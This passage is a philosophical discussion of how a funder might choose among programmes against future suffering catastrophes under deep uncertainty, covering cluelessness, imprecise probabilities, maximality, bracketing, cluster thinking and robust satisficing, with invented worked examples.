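Some philosophers think moral decisions should not be risk-averse at all. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximize expected value every time if they considered a long series of choices. This is persuasive for ordinary charity, where successes and failures soon average out, but at the funder's break-even point it would take about 10^14 independent grants before even one was likely to succeed.

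### What each rule advises

The table uses the invented limits and thresholds from the examples. The funder should choose the targeted programme when the difference made is above the "break-even" value.

| Rule | Advice to the funder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Break-even at 10^-14 | Fanaticism |
| Bounded value, limit of 10^15 years | Break-even at 10^-9 if there is little other suffering | Extra victims count for almost nothing |
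| Threshold of 10^-10 on the difference made | Break-even at 10^-10 | Ignores small contributions that add up |
| Threshold of 10^-10 on the catastrophe's probability | Break-even at 10^-14 | Depends on how finely one divides the risk |
| Tail discounting, 10^-10 at each end | Break-even at 10^-14 | Money pumps, and no limit on tiny changes to likelier risks |
| Epistemic rounding down | Pain relief, if the evidence cannot tell the difference made from zero and errors could be costly in both directions | May ignore a real chance to help |
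| Stochastic dominance, background width of 10^15 years | Targeted programme above about 10^-9, either programme below | No advice over most of the range |
| Risk aversion about outcomes, catastrophe at 10% | Break-even at about 7 × 10^-15 | Can favour extinction over survival |
| Risk aversion about the difference made | Break-even at about 5 × 10^-10 | Puts the funder's own contribution ahead of how things turn out |

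## When no single probability is justified

These break-even points help the funder only if it can tell which side of each one the targeted programme falls on. The advisers' estimates of the difference made range from 10^-18 to 10^-8. They may have no good reason to prefer any number in that range, and some may doubt that the difference is even positive.

### Small chances and unknown chances

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. The chance of drawing red is one in three. The chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two in three, and a player who knows only this has no basis for picking a number. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) discusses this urn, which comes from Daniel Ellsberg. The paper follows the economist Frank Knight in calling ignorance *risk* when the odds are known and *uncertainty* when they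 are not.

This distinction doesn't depend on the size of the probability. A ticket in a fair lottery of ten million tickets has a tiny chance of winning, but we know exactly what that chance is. An adviser who puts the probability of a suffering catastrophe at 10% may know far less about the true chance.

Suppose a ball is drawn from an urn in which one third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities explains both choices. The first makes sense only if black has a chance below one in three, and the second only if yellow does, but together black and yellow have a chance of two in three. People who choose this way are averse to ambiguity. Buchak, in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*,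 argues that this attitude can be a good reason to divide a donation among several charities.

An imprecise probability is a range or set of probabilities that someone holds in place of one number. Each member of the set is a complete assignment of probabilities that the person's evidence does not rule out. Each assignment gives every option an expected value, so each option has a set of expected values.

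Philosophers have no agreed rule for how wide the set of probabilities should be. Mogensen repeats a counterexample from James Joyce to the rule that it should include every chance the evidence allows. Someone draws a coin with one black side and one grey side from a collection in which every coin biased towards black has a partner equally biased towards grey. The drawn coin's chance of landing grey could be almost anything, but the right probability to assign is exactly 50%.

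### A programme that might backfire

Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, could plausibly increase or reduce suffering risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide describes alignment as neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing suffering risks from AI. It recommends research to reduce the risk of a "near miss", in which an AI system comes close to adopting human values but gets something important wrong. Such a system might create a great many sentient beings and treat them terribly, whereas a system that ignored human values might have no use for sentient beings.

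Suppose the example funder's targeted programme pays for alignment research. Two advisers agree that $10 million would shift a probability of 10^-7 from futures in which AI ignores human values to futures in which it roughly follows them. They disagree about how dangerous each kind of future is.

| Adviser | Chance of catastrophe if AI ignores human values | Chance if AI roughly follows them | Difference made | Expected years spared |
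|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 10% | Almost 0 | 10^-8 | 10^12 |
| Worried about near misses | 1% | 2% | −10^-9 | −10^11 |

The worried adviser expects the research to achieve its aims and thinks this would cause 10^11 extra years of severe suffering in expectation. If the funder has no basis for favouring either adviser, the set of probabilities has to include both views.

Three rules for choosing with such a set are:

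- **Maximality.** An option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value on every probability in the set.
- **The liberal rule.** An option is permissible only if it has the highest expected value on at least one probability in the set.
- **The worst-case rule.** The funder finds the lowest expected value of each option and chooses the option for which this is highest.

Leaving its indirect effects aside, pain relief spares 10^6 years on both views. The targeted programme is far better than pain relief on the hopeful view and far worse on the worried one, so maximality permits either. The two programmes are not equally good, because if they were, helping one more patient would make pain relief the better choice. Pain relief could become a thousand times more effective and the funder could still choose either. Maximality would require pain relief only if it spared more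 than 10^12 years.

The original range, from 10^-18 to 10^-8, also extends to both sides of the 10^-14 break-even point, so maximality gives no ranking there either. But if the disaster involved 10^25 years of suffering instead of 10^20, every estimate in that range would favour the targeted programme. When the programme might backfire, a bigger catastrophe would not produce a ranking, because it magnifies the possible harm as much as the possible benefit. The arguments for fanaticism depend on knowing that an action makes the catastrophe less likely.

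The worst-case rule favours pain relief, since sparing 10^6 years of suffering is better than adding 10^11. Mogensen doubts that rationality could require people to act as if the most pessimistic estimate of each option were correct. He also notes that the rule can lead someone to pay to avoid free information.

The liberal rule agrees with maximality when there are only two options, but they can differ when there are three. Suppose another charity works against alignment research, and the advisers' numbers for it are reversed. Each adviser then ranks a different AI programme first, and neither ranks pain relief first. The liberal rule therefore forbids pain relief, even though it is the only programme that neither adviser thinks harmful. Maximality permits pain relief because neither AI programme is better than it according to both advisers. Mogensen claims only that nobody can rule out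 maximality, not that it is correct.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Cluelessness means having no justified view on whether an action's total effects are good or bad. It is a problem for ordinary decisions as well as speculative ones. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. Helping her slightly delays other people, and a delay of seconds can change which child a couple conceives. The effects of helping then include that child's whole life and everything it leads to.

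The effects of helping an old lady do not fade over time, and they are unlikely to cancel out. If a million independent effects are each equally likely to make the world one unit better or one unit worse, the total will be about 800 units from zero on average. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping her will turn out for the best.

Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness and argues that it is harmless. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The expected long-term effects therefore cancel, even though the actual ones do not, so we can decide whether to help based on the benefit to her. Hiller and Hasan rely on a similar symmetry in their reply to Pascal's mugger.

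Cluelessness is *complex* when there are reasons to think one action's unforeseeable effects would tend to be substantially better, different reasons to think the other action's would be, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is giving out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives may increase the population, which might be good or bad, and the arguments on each side are not symmetrical. Treating them as exactly balanced would be as arbitrary as any other weighting.

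The two advisers' dispute about near misses is complex in this sense. They have different theories of how AI causes suffering, one about indifferent AI and the other about nearly aligned AI. Because neither theory is simply the reverse of the other, the funder can't assume they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects Greaves's distinction and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

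Greaves is unsure how serious a problem complex cluelessness is. People choose degrees, jobs and whether to have children with good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most learn to live with this, and someone who froze at every such choice would seem unwell rather than rational. Greaves suggests that donors' discomfort may be a similar overreaction, or may have a source her three conditions do not capture. But a person choosing a job usually knows which effects matter most, while the funder may not.

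### Whether charity has the same problem

Mogensen applies complex cluelessness to a choice that many people consider easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a critically ill child. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. Saving a life is much better than granting a wish if other things are equal, but Mogensen argues that nobody knows whether other things are equal.

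Bednets may increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population could strain the environment but also produce more inventions. Any of these effects might slightly change the risk of human extinction, and on some estimates of the future's size, even a change of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would matter more than the lives saved. If the donor's set contains a probability on which granting a wish does more good overall, maximality permits giving to Make-A-Wish.

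The same reasoning applies to the example funder's pain-relief programme. Suppose its effects on economic growth or politics might raise or lower the probability of the 10^20-year catastrophe by 10^-13. That would add or prevent 10^7 expected years of suffering, ten times the programme's direct benefit. The worst-case rule would still rank pain relief above alignment research, but it would rank leaving the money in the bank above both if doing so had no effect on the catastrophe.

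Mogensen doubts that maximality would make far-future projects obligatory, because there is no good evidence that they achieve their ultimate aims and their results take too long for anyone to observe. In his view, near-term and long-term causes are both permissible for a funder who accepts imprecise probabilities and maximality, but neither is required. He is still inclined to believe the usual recommendations of effective altruists, but he knows of no decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain everyone is.

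His argument rests largely on the intuition that a reasonable set of probabilities would be wide enough to include the unfavourable cases. Greaves herself disagrees about AI. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, she and William MacAskill doubt that any reasonable set contains a probability on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. If they are right, such work passes even maximality's demanding test, at least for someone who aims to save lives, but a funder who aims to prevent suffering still has to consider near misses.

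### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The advisers have at least described the futures they disagree about. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that futures people have described only vaguely, or not at all, create an even bigger problem. The hypothesis "misaligned AI takes over" covers worlds of very different value, including one in which the AI leaves humans 1% of the resources within reach. A further catch-all hypothesis covers everything nobody has thought of.

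Finding a new possibility should change one's view of the catch-all, but it is unclear how. DiGiovanni gives the example of someone campaigning for the welfare of digital minds who learns that public sympathy for AI systems could make it easier for dangerous ones to take over. Whether the campaigner should now expect undiscovered considerations to count against campaigning too depends on how people come across ideas. A bias towards action may draw attention to reasons for intervening, while other biases may do the opposite. The considerations on any list may therefore be a poor sample of the ones that exist.

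DiGiovanni uses the example of work on AI control, which aims to limit the harm that misaligned AI systems can do. He assigns a range of values to each of four long-term futures, and a range to the work's effect on each future's probability. The table shows two calculations using numbers from those ranges. They differ only in the value given to a future run by fairly benevolent humans.

| Who shapes the future | Change in probability | Value, hopeful case | Contribution | Value, gloomy case | Contribution |
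|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −2 points | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +1 point | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.0058** | | **−0.0122** |

In both cases, the work cuts the chance of a rogue AI future by two percentage points, but in the gloomy case the futures that replace it are worse on average. Other calculations change sign because the work makes AI companies complacent or makes a different catastrophe more likely. DiGiovanni admits that he made the numbers up and says their arbitrariness is deliberate, since he sees no reason to narrow them down. The calculations show that the sign can change within ranges he finds reasonable, but not that those ranges are reasonable. Someone who is confident that human control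 would be better than a rogue AI would reject the gloomy case.

He then applies the same test as maximality and concludes that impartial concern for everyone's welfare gives no reason to prefer one strategy to another, whether near-term or long-term. Even a strategy that is certainly better than doing nothing may not be better than one with disputed effects. For example, if pain relief had no indirect effects, it would be better than inaction under every probability, but neither could be ranked against the alignment programme.

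In *Cluelessness* (2026), a summary of the argument and the replies to it, DiGiovanni adds that cluelessness does not make every choice arbitrary, because people can still act on other values. He tells readers who think some cautious strategies escape the problem, such as saving resources until the situation is clearer, to pursue those instead of the more popular ones, though his own conclusion makes no exception for cautious strategies.

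### Bracketing the unclear effects

Most people would buy the bednets and not worry about their effect on the distant future. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) try to turn this intuition into a decision theory in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. *Bracketing* means setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and choosing based on the rest. In their "bottom-up" version, the funder sets aside the beneficiaries for whom it is unclear which option is better.

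In the example, the patients clearly do better if the funder pays for pain relief. If it is unclear which programme is better for beings in the far future, the funder sets them aside and chooses pain relief. The far-future effects need not add up to zero and may be enormous, but they give the funder no usable reason to choose either programme. Bracketing thus tends to favour near-term causes, and DiGiovanni thinks that people who accept it should arguably put those causes first.

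This result is less secure than it looks. A reader of the forum post *Bracketing cluelessness* pointed out that many people who work on long-term risks think AI could soon kill the people who receive bednets. If they are right, AI safety work also affects identifiable people in the near term, and a donor can't set it aside just because its later effects are unclear.

The answer can also depend on how the funder groups the effects. Alignment research makes catastrophe from indifferent AI less likely and catastrophe from a near miss more likely. Each effect is clear on its own, but their total is unclear. A funder who considered only the patients and the potential victims of indifferent AI would choose alignment research, while one who considered only the patients and the potential victims of a near miss would choose pain relief. The funder could avoid this conflict by setting aside all far-future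 effects, but would need a reason to draw the line there.

### Acting on a best guess

The funder has to do something with the $10 million, so it could use the most plausible probability. Lewis (2023) argues in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that giving a sharp best guess is not false precision if one also admits deep uncertainty about it. One can express that uncertainty through the guess's *resilience*, or how much it would change in response to new evidence. For example, someone might assign 50% both to a well-tested coin landing heads and to an unknown candidate winning an election. One more toss would hardly change the first probability, but a single opinion poll could change the second a lot. On this view, a single probability and a measure of its resilience are enough to describe the person's situation, so a set of probabilities is unnecessary.

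DiGiovanni replies that having to choose does not show that there is an impartial reason for the choice. A person at an unmarked fork must go left or right, but being forced to choose provides no information about which way leads home. He also denies that an intuitive guess can settle the choice, because the intuition is one more piece of evidence to weigh against the rest.

A calculation shows how much a best guess can demand. Suppose the alignment programme will either lower the probability of catastrophe by 10^-9 or raise it by the same amount. If the funder thinks the good outcome has a 50.001% chance, the expected difference made is

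0.50001 × 10^-9 − 0.49999 × 10^-9 = 2 × 10^-14

That spares 2 × 10^6 years in expectation, twice as many as pain relief. If the chance of the good outcome is 49.999%, the programme instead adds 2 × 10^6 years. The best-guess reply gives the funder an answer, but in a case this finely balanced the answer depends on telling these two chances apart, which nobody can do. The reply is much more convincing when the adviser has specific evidence for, say, 70%.

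A best guess does not automatically favour the long term either. DiGiovanni thinks people who rely on one should account for as many strange considerations as possible and then look for whatever is best, rather than ignore those considerations and keep their existing priorities.

Refusing to settle on a number can also lead someone to pass up a guaranteed profit. Mogensen discusses a problem from the philosopher Adam Elga, presented here with slightly simplified numbers. Someone's probability that a party will win an election ranges from 20% to 80%. Bet A pays $15 if the party loses and costs $10 if it wins. Bet B pays $15 if the party wins and costs $10 if it loses. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But the expected value of each bet ranges from −$5 to $10, so maximality allows the person to refuse A and then refuse B.

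Someone who knows that both bets are coming can avoid this by treating them as one decision. Mogensen notes that anyone who calls the two refusals irrational must deny that a series of individually rational choices is always rational. DiGiovanni rejects the related money-pump arguments because they assume that people should judge each decision separately from the plan it belongs to. A funder would need to consider two grants together if one helped only when near misses were the main danger and the other helped only when they were not. Each grant might look optional on its own, but together they could guarantee some benefit.

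Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) raises another objection to maximality. He argues that probabilities range gradually from more to less plausible, with no sharp line between those that belong in the set and those that do not. Yet maximality can make the choice depend entirely on where the line falls. Suppose the lowest estimate of the difference made is 2 × 10^-14. Every estimate is then above the break-even point, and the funder must choose the targeted programme under maximality. If the funder extends the set slightly to include 5 × 10^-15, the programme becomes optional, however implausible that estimate is.

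This is a good objection when one extreme estimate blocks a conclusion that all the others support. It is less useful for settling the dispute about near misses if both advisers' views are well within the range of reasonable opinion.

Vinding wrote the essay for a competition linked to the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), which invited responses to DiGiovanni's argument. It shared second place among 76 entries, according to *Results cluelessness critiques competition*. The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, saw promise in the winning essays but had not significantly changed their minds, and they did not award a further prize of up to $50,000. All three had helped develop the arguments the essays criticized, so their verdict is weak evidence that the critics failed.

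### Uncertain outcomes and reliable strategies

A chess player can't foresee how a game will end but still knows that some strategies are better than others. Vinding (2022), in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*, finds the same pattern in politics, sport, business and engineering. He accepts that helping all sentient beings involves more uncertainty, but argues that people can still identify some reasonably robust strategies for reducing suffering, meaning ones that do acceptably well under many different assumptions.

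The chess analogy shows that strategies can be predictable even when outcomes are not. But chess players have fixed rules and a huge record of finished games to learn from. DiGiovanni thinks intuitive judgements about strategy deserve trust when people understand the mechanisms well and have succeeded consistently in similar situations. He thinks neither condition holds for the far future, and people who try to improve it have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions. Vinding's argument is therefore more persuasive for strategies whose benefits depend on familiar mechanisms, such as cooperation between rival groups, than for a bet on one kind of AI research.

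Vinding also defends a virtue-based answer, which does not require the funder to compare total consequences. A compassionate person has a reason to relieve a patient's agony whatever happens in a million years. DiGiovanni agrees that virtues such as compassion, and rules such as avoiding dishonesty, can guide people who are clueless about total consequences. This supports pain relief most directly, because the patients exist and their need is obvious. But compassion can also extend to the possible victims of a future catastrophe, and it does not determine how much of the $10 million the funder should spend on them.

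## Choosing by robustness or qualitative judgement

A funder who can't defend any single probability can still ask whether a programme improves conditions that matter for many kinds of catastrophe, whether it would do some good even if the funder's assumptions were wrong, and who would suffer if it failed. Answering these questions doesn't require multiplying a probability by an estimate of scale, although the answers often depend on unstated probabilities.

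### Conditions that make many bad futures likelier

Bad government doesn't cause earthquakes, but it slows the rescue, so more people die. Disaster planners call such a condition a risk factor. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann applies the idea to suffering catastrophes, because he finds that describing individual scenarios tends to be highly speculative. He lists four factors:

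- **Advanced technology.** If humanity never settles space, the possible amount of suffering stays limited. Baumann does not consider technology bad in itself, but it raises the stakes.
- **Too little prevention.** Powerful people may not know about the danger, may feel too much competitive pressure to take precautions, or may not care about the victims.
- **Weak security and law enforcement.** Some people want to harm others, and the authorities may be unable to stop them, particularly if powerful AI agents are widespread.
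- **Polarization.** Groups whose values have little in common find it hard to compromise, and their conflicts may escalate.

Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, if few people care about suffering but politics still produces fair compromises, those few may be able to win protections for the victims that require little sacrifice from others.

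An invented example shows why this matters to a funder. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million with no factors present, and each factor multiplies it by ten. In a world with one factor, removing it lowers the probability from 10^-5 to 10^-6. In a world with all four, removing one lowers the probability from 10^-2 to 10^-3, a reduction a thousand times as large. The funder would then do the most good by preparing for worlds in which several factors occur together. However, the multiplier is arbitrary, and Baumann gives reasons to expect the interaction but doesn't measure it.

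To use the list, a funder has to know whether a programme makes a factor better or worse, but not how likely a catastrophe is. People can disagree even about whether a programme helps or harms. Many worry about weapons that favour the attacker, because such weapons make striking first tempting. Baumann thinks strong defences may be a bigger concern for suffering risks, since nobody could deter a ruler with an impregnable territory from tormenting the beings inside it. A funder who paid for better defences to make the world more stable might make a suffering catastrophe more likely.

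### Targeted and broad programmes

Work on a risk factor is broad rather than targeted. In his guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni treats this difference as a matter of degree.

Targeted work starts with a clear model of a pathway. If advanced AI systems might fight destructive wars, researchers can look for bargaining methods that systems with different ideas of fairness would all have an incentive to adopt. AI companies can improve their security so that malevolent people can't take control of powerful systems. Work like this changes only a few things, which makes harmful side effects easier to spot. But if the model leaves out something crucial, the work may achieve far less than its designers expect.

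Broad work depends less on any single model. Besides stable institutions, DiGiovanni's examples include promoting norms against risking large-scale suffering and preparing knowledge for later generations. Those generations will understand the dangers better but have less time to act. He reasons that a suffering catastrophe can happen only if the most powerful agents don't care enough to prevent it, so making people care more about suffering might reduce every kind of suffering risk.

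The drawback of broad work is that it has many unintended effects. People who care about more kinds of beings might create more of those beings when they settle space, and some might have miserable lives. Campaigns can also provoke opposition. If one group lobbies against space exploration and another lobbies for it, their efforts may cancel out, and both might have achieved more by negotiating.

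DiGiovanni finds it unclear which approach is better under deep uncertainty. Vinding points out that a heavy tail can contain many separate sources of suffering. This favours broad work, but only if the work's side effects are small. The choice depends on whether the funder is more likely to miss a pathway or a side effect, and there is no general answer to that.

### Limiting the weight of any one argument

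A funder can also use an expected-value calculation but limit its influence on the decision. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky illustrates this with a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might make space colonization more likely.

A *sequence thinker* puts everything into one calculation. In Karnofsky's example, this person halves the estimate for the vaccination charity twice to allow for errors. They cut the estimate for the space charity by 95% because it is speculative, by 75% because of doubts about the organization, by 80% because experts seem to prefer vaccination, and by another 95% because charities like the vaccination one have a better track record. The remaining fraction is

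0.05 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1/8,000

The vaccination estimate has fallen by a factor of only four. But the space charity still ranks above vaccination if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher. That is quite possible when the calculation includes everyone who might ever live in space.

A *cluster thinker* considers the same facts but gives each one limited weight. The calculation counts in favour of the space charity, but not by much, because it is so uncertain. The vaccination charity has a more reliable estimate, a better organization, expert support and a better track record, so the cluster thinker chooses it. For a cluster thinker, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another carries no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times better.

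This limit depends on how well supported the argument is, unlike a bound on value or a threshold for small probabilities. Karnofsky calls an argument robust if its conclusion would probably survive more information and better reasoning. If the evidence for the example funder's targeted programme were as good as that behind a well-tested engineering calculation, a cluster thinker would decide by calculation.

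Karnofsky gives several reasons for the limit:

- **One bad step can ruin a long argument.** Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, depends on ten claims. Hanson gives each a probability of 50–80%. At 65% each, the chance that all ten hold is about 1.3%. If one of them deserved a probability of 10^-5 instead, the chance would be two in ten million.
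- **Good forecasting systems combine several models.** If one part of such a system gave an answer 10^10 times larger than the others, its designers would suspect a coding error.
- **People can't always correct their own judgement.** A drunk person may have an elaborate argument for jumping from a height. Any discount they apply to the argument will come from the same impaired mind, so they need a limit that holds whatever the argument concludes.

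These are good reasons to distrust a surprising calculation, but not to ignore its size altogether. The result also depends on how the funder counts the considerations. Expert opinion and a good track record may rest on the same evidence, in which case counting them separately counts that evidence twice. Karnofsky thinks neither style is ideal. He prefers cluster thinking for final decisions and sequence thinking for finding new ideas. He admits that he at first resisted several ideas he now considers extremely important, including other people's views on the most worrying global catastrophic risks, because they seemed to rest on naïve chains of logic.

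### Testing plans against many futures

Policy analysts speak of *deep uncertainty* when they can list plausible outcomes but can't say which are more likely, or when they know only that they do not know. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine a method for such cases called Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organization RAND. They illustrate it with a study of climate policy by Robalino and Lempert, who proceeded roughly as follows:

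1. They built a computer model in which many simulated agents decided how much energy to use, and these decisions affected the economy.
2. They chose three policies to compare: a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two.
3. They set plausible ranges for the uncertain inputs. There were far too many combinations to test, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 that could stand in for the rest.
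4. They identified the five inputs that mattered most for the decision and varied those. In each future, they measured every policy's *regret*, which is how much worse it did than the best of the three.
5. They looked for the conditions under which each policy did well. The combination could beat the tax alone if people had varied preferences and there were large gains from mass production or from learning about new technology.
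6. They searched the full range of futures for cases that contradicted their recommendation. Analysts who find such cases can revise the policies and start again.

Much of the purpose of robustness analysis is to revise the options. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of flood planners who use their first results to design new arrangements of walls and improve their list of possible futures.

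Lempert and his colleagues sometimes present the method only as a way to find the important trade-offs, but they also recommend choosing a robust strategy over one that is best on a single forecast. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) defend a similar rule, which they call *robust satisficing*. The decision-maker decides what outcome would be good enough, then chooses the option that produces such an outcome under the widest set of circumstances.

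Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody can know yet whether people who follow this advice get better results from policies meant to work over the very long term, because the tools are too new. Existing studies cover how decision-makers use and perceive the tools. For now, the case for robust satisficing has to rest on whether the rule itself is sensible.

### Three scenarios for the example funder

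The example funder has no simulation of suffering catastrophes, but can try the same approach with a small table. The figures are invented and show the expected years of severe suffering that each programme would prevent in each scenario. A negative number means the programme adds suffering. The scenarios have no assigned probabilities.

| Scenario | Targeted | Broad | Present-day |
|---|---|---|---|
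| The pathway is as modelled | 10^9 | 10^8 | 10^6 |
| The danger comes by another pathway | 0 | 10^8 | 10^6 |
| The programme backfires | −10^8 | −10^5 | 10^6 |

Each programme is best in exactly one scenario, so counting first places produces a three-way tie. Other rules produce a single winner, but which programme wins depends on the rule.

| Rule | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spare at least 10^5 years in as many scenarios as possible | Present-day | Succeeds in three scenarios, against two for broad and one for targeted |
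| Spare at least 10^7 years in as many scenarios as possible | Broad | Succeeds in two, against one for targeted and none for present-day |
| Spare at least 5 × 10^8 years in as many scenarios as possible | Targeted | Succeeds in one, and the others in none |
| Make the largest regret as small as possible (minimax regret) | Targeted | Largest regret is about 10^8, against 9 × 10^8 for broad and almost 10^9 for present-day |
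| The same, with regret as a fraction of the best result available | Present-day | Largest regret is 0.999, against 1.1 for broad and 101 for targeted |
| Make the worst result as good as possible | Present-day | Worst result is 10^6, against −10^5 for broad and −10^8 for targeted |

Supporters of any of the three programmes could therefore call theirs the robust choice. "Robust" means little here until they specify which decision rule they are using and, if it is satisficing, what threshold they have set.

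Minimax regret favours the programme that can do the most harm, because it treats failing to prevent 9 × 10^8 years of suffering as worse than causing 10^8. A funder who thinks that causing suffering is much worse than failing to prevent it would need to change the numbers before using this rule.

Satisficing has a different weakness: it ignores how badly a programme fails. At a threshold of 10^7, the funder would choose the broad programme even if backfiring added 10^9 years of suffering instead of 10^5, because the programme would still be satisfactory in two scenarios.

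A funder's choice of threshold also determines whether a safe programme such as pain relief can compete with risky ones. Pain relief spares 10^6 years in every scenario, so it is satisfactory either in all of them or in none. No programme can beat it if the threshold is 10^6 or lower, and it can't beat any programme if the threshold is higher.

### Why "good enough" might be the right aim

Mogensen and Thorstad defend satisficing with an analogy to elections. They treat each probability assignment the evidence allows as a voter. If every voter names only the option with the highest expected value, the result resembles plurality voting. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

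A well-known flaw of plurality voting is that an option can lose because it is split into similar versions. In one example, 60% of voters prefer a combined climate policy and 40% prefer a tax, so the combined policy wins. If the ballot offers two versions of the combined policy, its supporters split 30–30 and the tax wins. Approval voting avoids this, since most people who approve of one version will approve of the other. This matters for funders because they can divide almost any programme into several versions, and their ranking should not depend on whether they do.

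The two methods can disagree about the example funder's programmes. Suppose every way of dividing the probability among the three scenarios gets an equal vote. The targeted programme has the highest expected value on 81% of these divisions, so it wins under plurality voting. But the broad programme wins under approval voting, because its expected value is at least 10^7 years on 99% of the divisions, compared with 89% for the targeted programme.

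Mogensen and Thorstad argue that the threshold should be a fixed amount. Lempert and his colleagues usually define a satisfactory result as one with low regret, but regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose the example funder could also choose a fourth programme, which would spare 2 × 10^9 years if the danger came by another pathway, add 10^9 years if the pathway were as modelled, and change nothing in the remaining scenario. A funder using minimax regret would then choose the broad programme instead of the targeted one, even though it rejects the new programme and the figures for the original three haven't changed.

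They add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect were about to make Earth uninhabitable and nobody could prevent it, every policy would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

This is a good argument for satisficing over a rule that counts only first places, but a weaker one for satisficing in general, because a rule that took account of how good or bad each outcome was might do better than both. Mogensen and Thorstad recognize the related problem that other voting methods need no threshold, and one of them might be better than approval voting.

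### Who bears the risk

The rules so far compare outcomes regardless of who is responsible for them or who is affected. Knutsson starts from these questions, drawing on the ethics of risk, where it matters who bears a risk, who stands to benefit, who makes the decision, and whether the people at risk have consented.

Few people would object to a hermit swimming alone for pleasure, since he risks only his own life. Knutsson finds a risk much harder to justify when one person exposes another to great harm for the sake of a *pure benefit*, meaning one that does not reduce anything bad. For example, it seems right for a driver to put pedestrians in slightly more danger while rushing an injured stranger to hospital to save them from chronic pain, but not to drive the same way just to make someone's pleasure more intense.

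Knutsson applies this to plans for filling space with happy lives. These plans would expose future beings to a risk of extreme suffering to which they cannot consent. The victims would probably not be compensated either, because the happy beings in a good future would be different individuals from the victims in a bad one. He concludes that people who want to prevent extinction or create future happiness should generally take only measures that reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of large-scale severe suffering.

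Pain relief does well on this test. Treating an older person's joint pain has little effect on who will exist and creates little risk for anyone else. Work against suffering catastrophes also avoids trading one person's suffering for another's pure benefit, and Knutsson expects the main objection to be that the money could do something more important. He is particularly interested in measures that help people now and later. For example, giving victims of a war of aggression the means to recover and defend themselves relieves their suffering and may discourage future aggressors. He also suggests encouraging traits such as compassion, caution and contentment.

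His approach gives the funder a reason to treat causing 10^8 years of suffering as worse than failing to prevent them. But it is unclear what it means for a programme not to increase the risk. If it means that the programme must have no chance of backfiring, the condition rules out both long-term programmes, and pain relief too if its indirect effects could be harmful. If it means that the programme must not increase the risk overall, the funder has to weigh the chance of backfiring against the chance of success, and the funder looked for another method because it was clueless about that balance.

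Some readers will also reject the idea of pure benefits. Knutsson doubts that anything has positive value, though he says his analysis doesn't simply apply that view. Someone who thinks happy lives are valuable could reply that people impose small risks on others for pleasure all the time, for instance by driving to a party. Knutsson can answer that parties relieve boredom, so they aren't pure benefits, but this makes pure benefits so rare that we can learn little about them from examples in ordinary life.

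### Whether the probabilities have really gone

Critics can object that all these methods hide probabilities instead of avoiding them. In the scenario table, the targeted programme spares 10^9 years because it lowers the probability of a 10^20-year disaster by 10^-11. Choosing which scenarios to list also involves a judgement about probability, since leaving one out means treating it as too unlikely to matter.

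A critic can also work out which probabilities would justify a choice for someone who maximizes expected value. The targeted programme does better than the broad one by 9 × 10^8 years if the pathway is as modelled, and worse by about 10^8 years otherwise. If *p* is the probability that the pathway is as modelled, the two programmes are equal when

p × 9 × 10^8 = (1 − p) × 10^8

which gives *p* = 10%. Choosing the broad programme therefore makes sense only if *p* is below about 10%. Choosing pain relief over the broad programme makes sense only if the broad programme is about 99% likely to backfire.

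A funder who rejects expected value as the decision rule can fairly object that these numbers depend on it, but then needs a reason for rejecting it. A funder who picks pain relief because it meets a threshold of 10^5, and does not think the broad programme is 99% likely to backfire, gives up a great deal of expected benefit for reliability.

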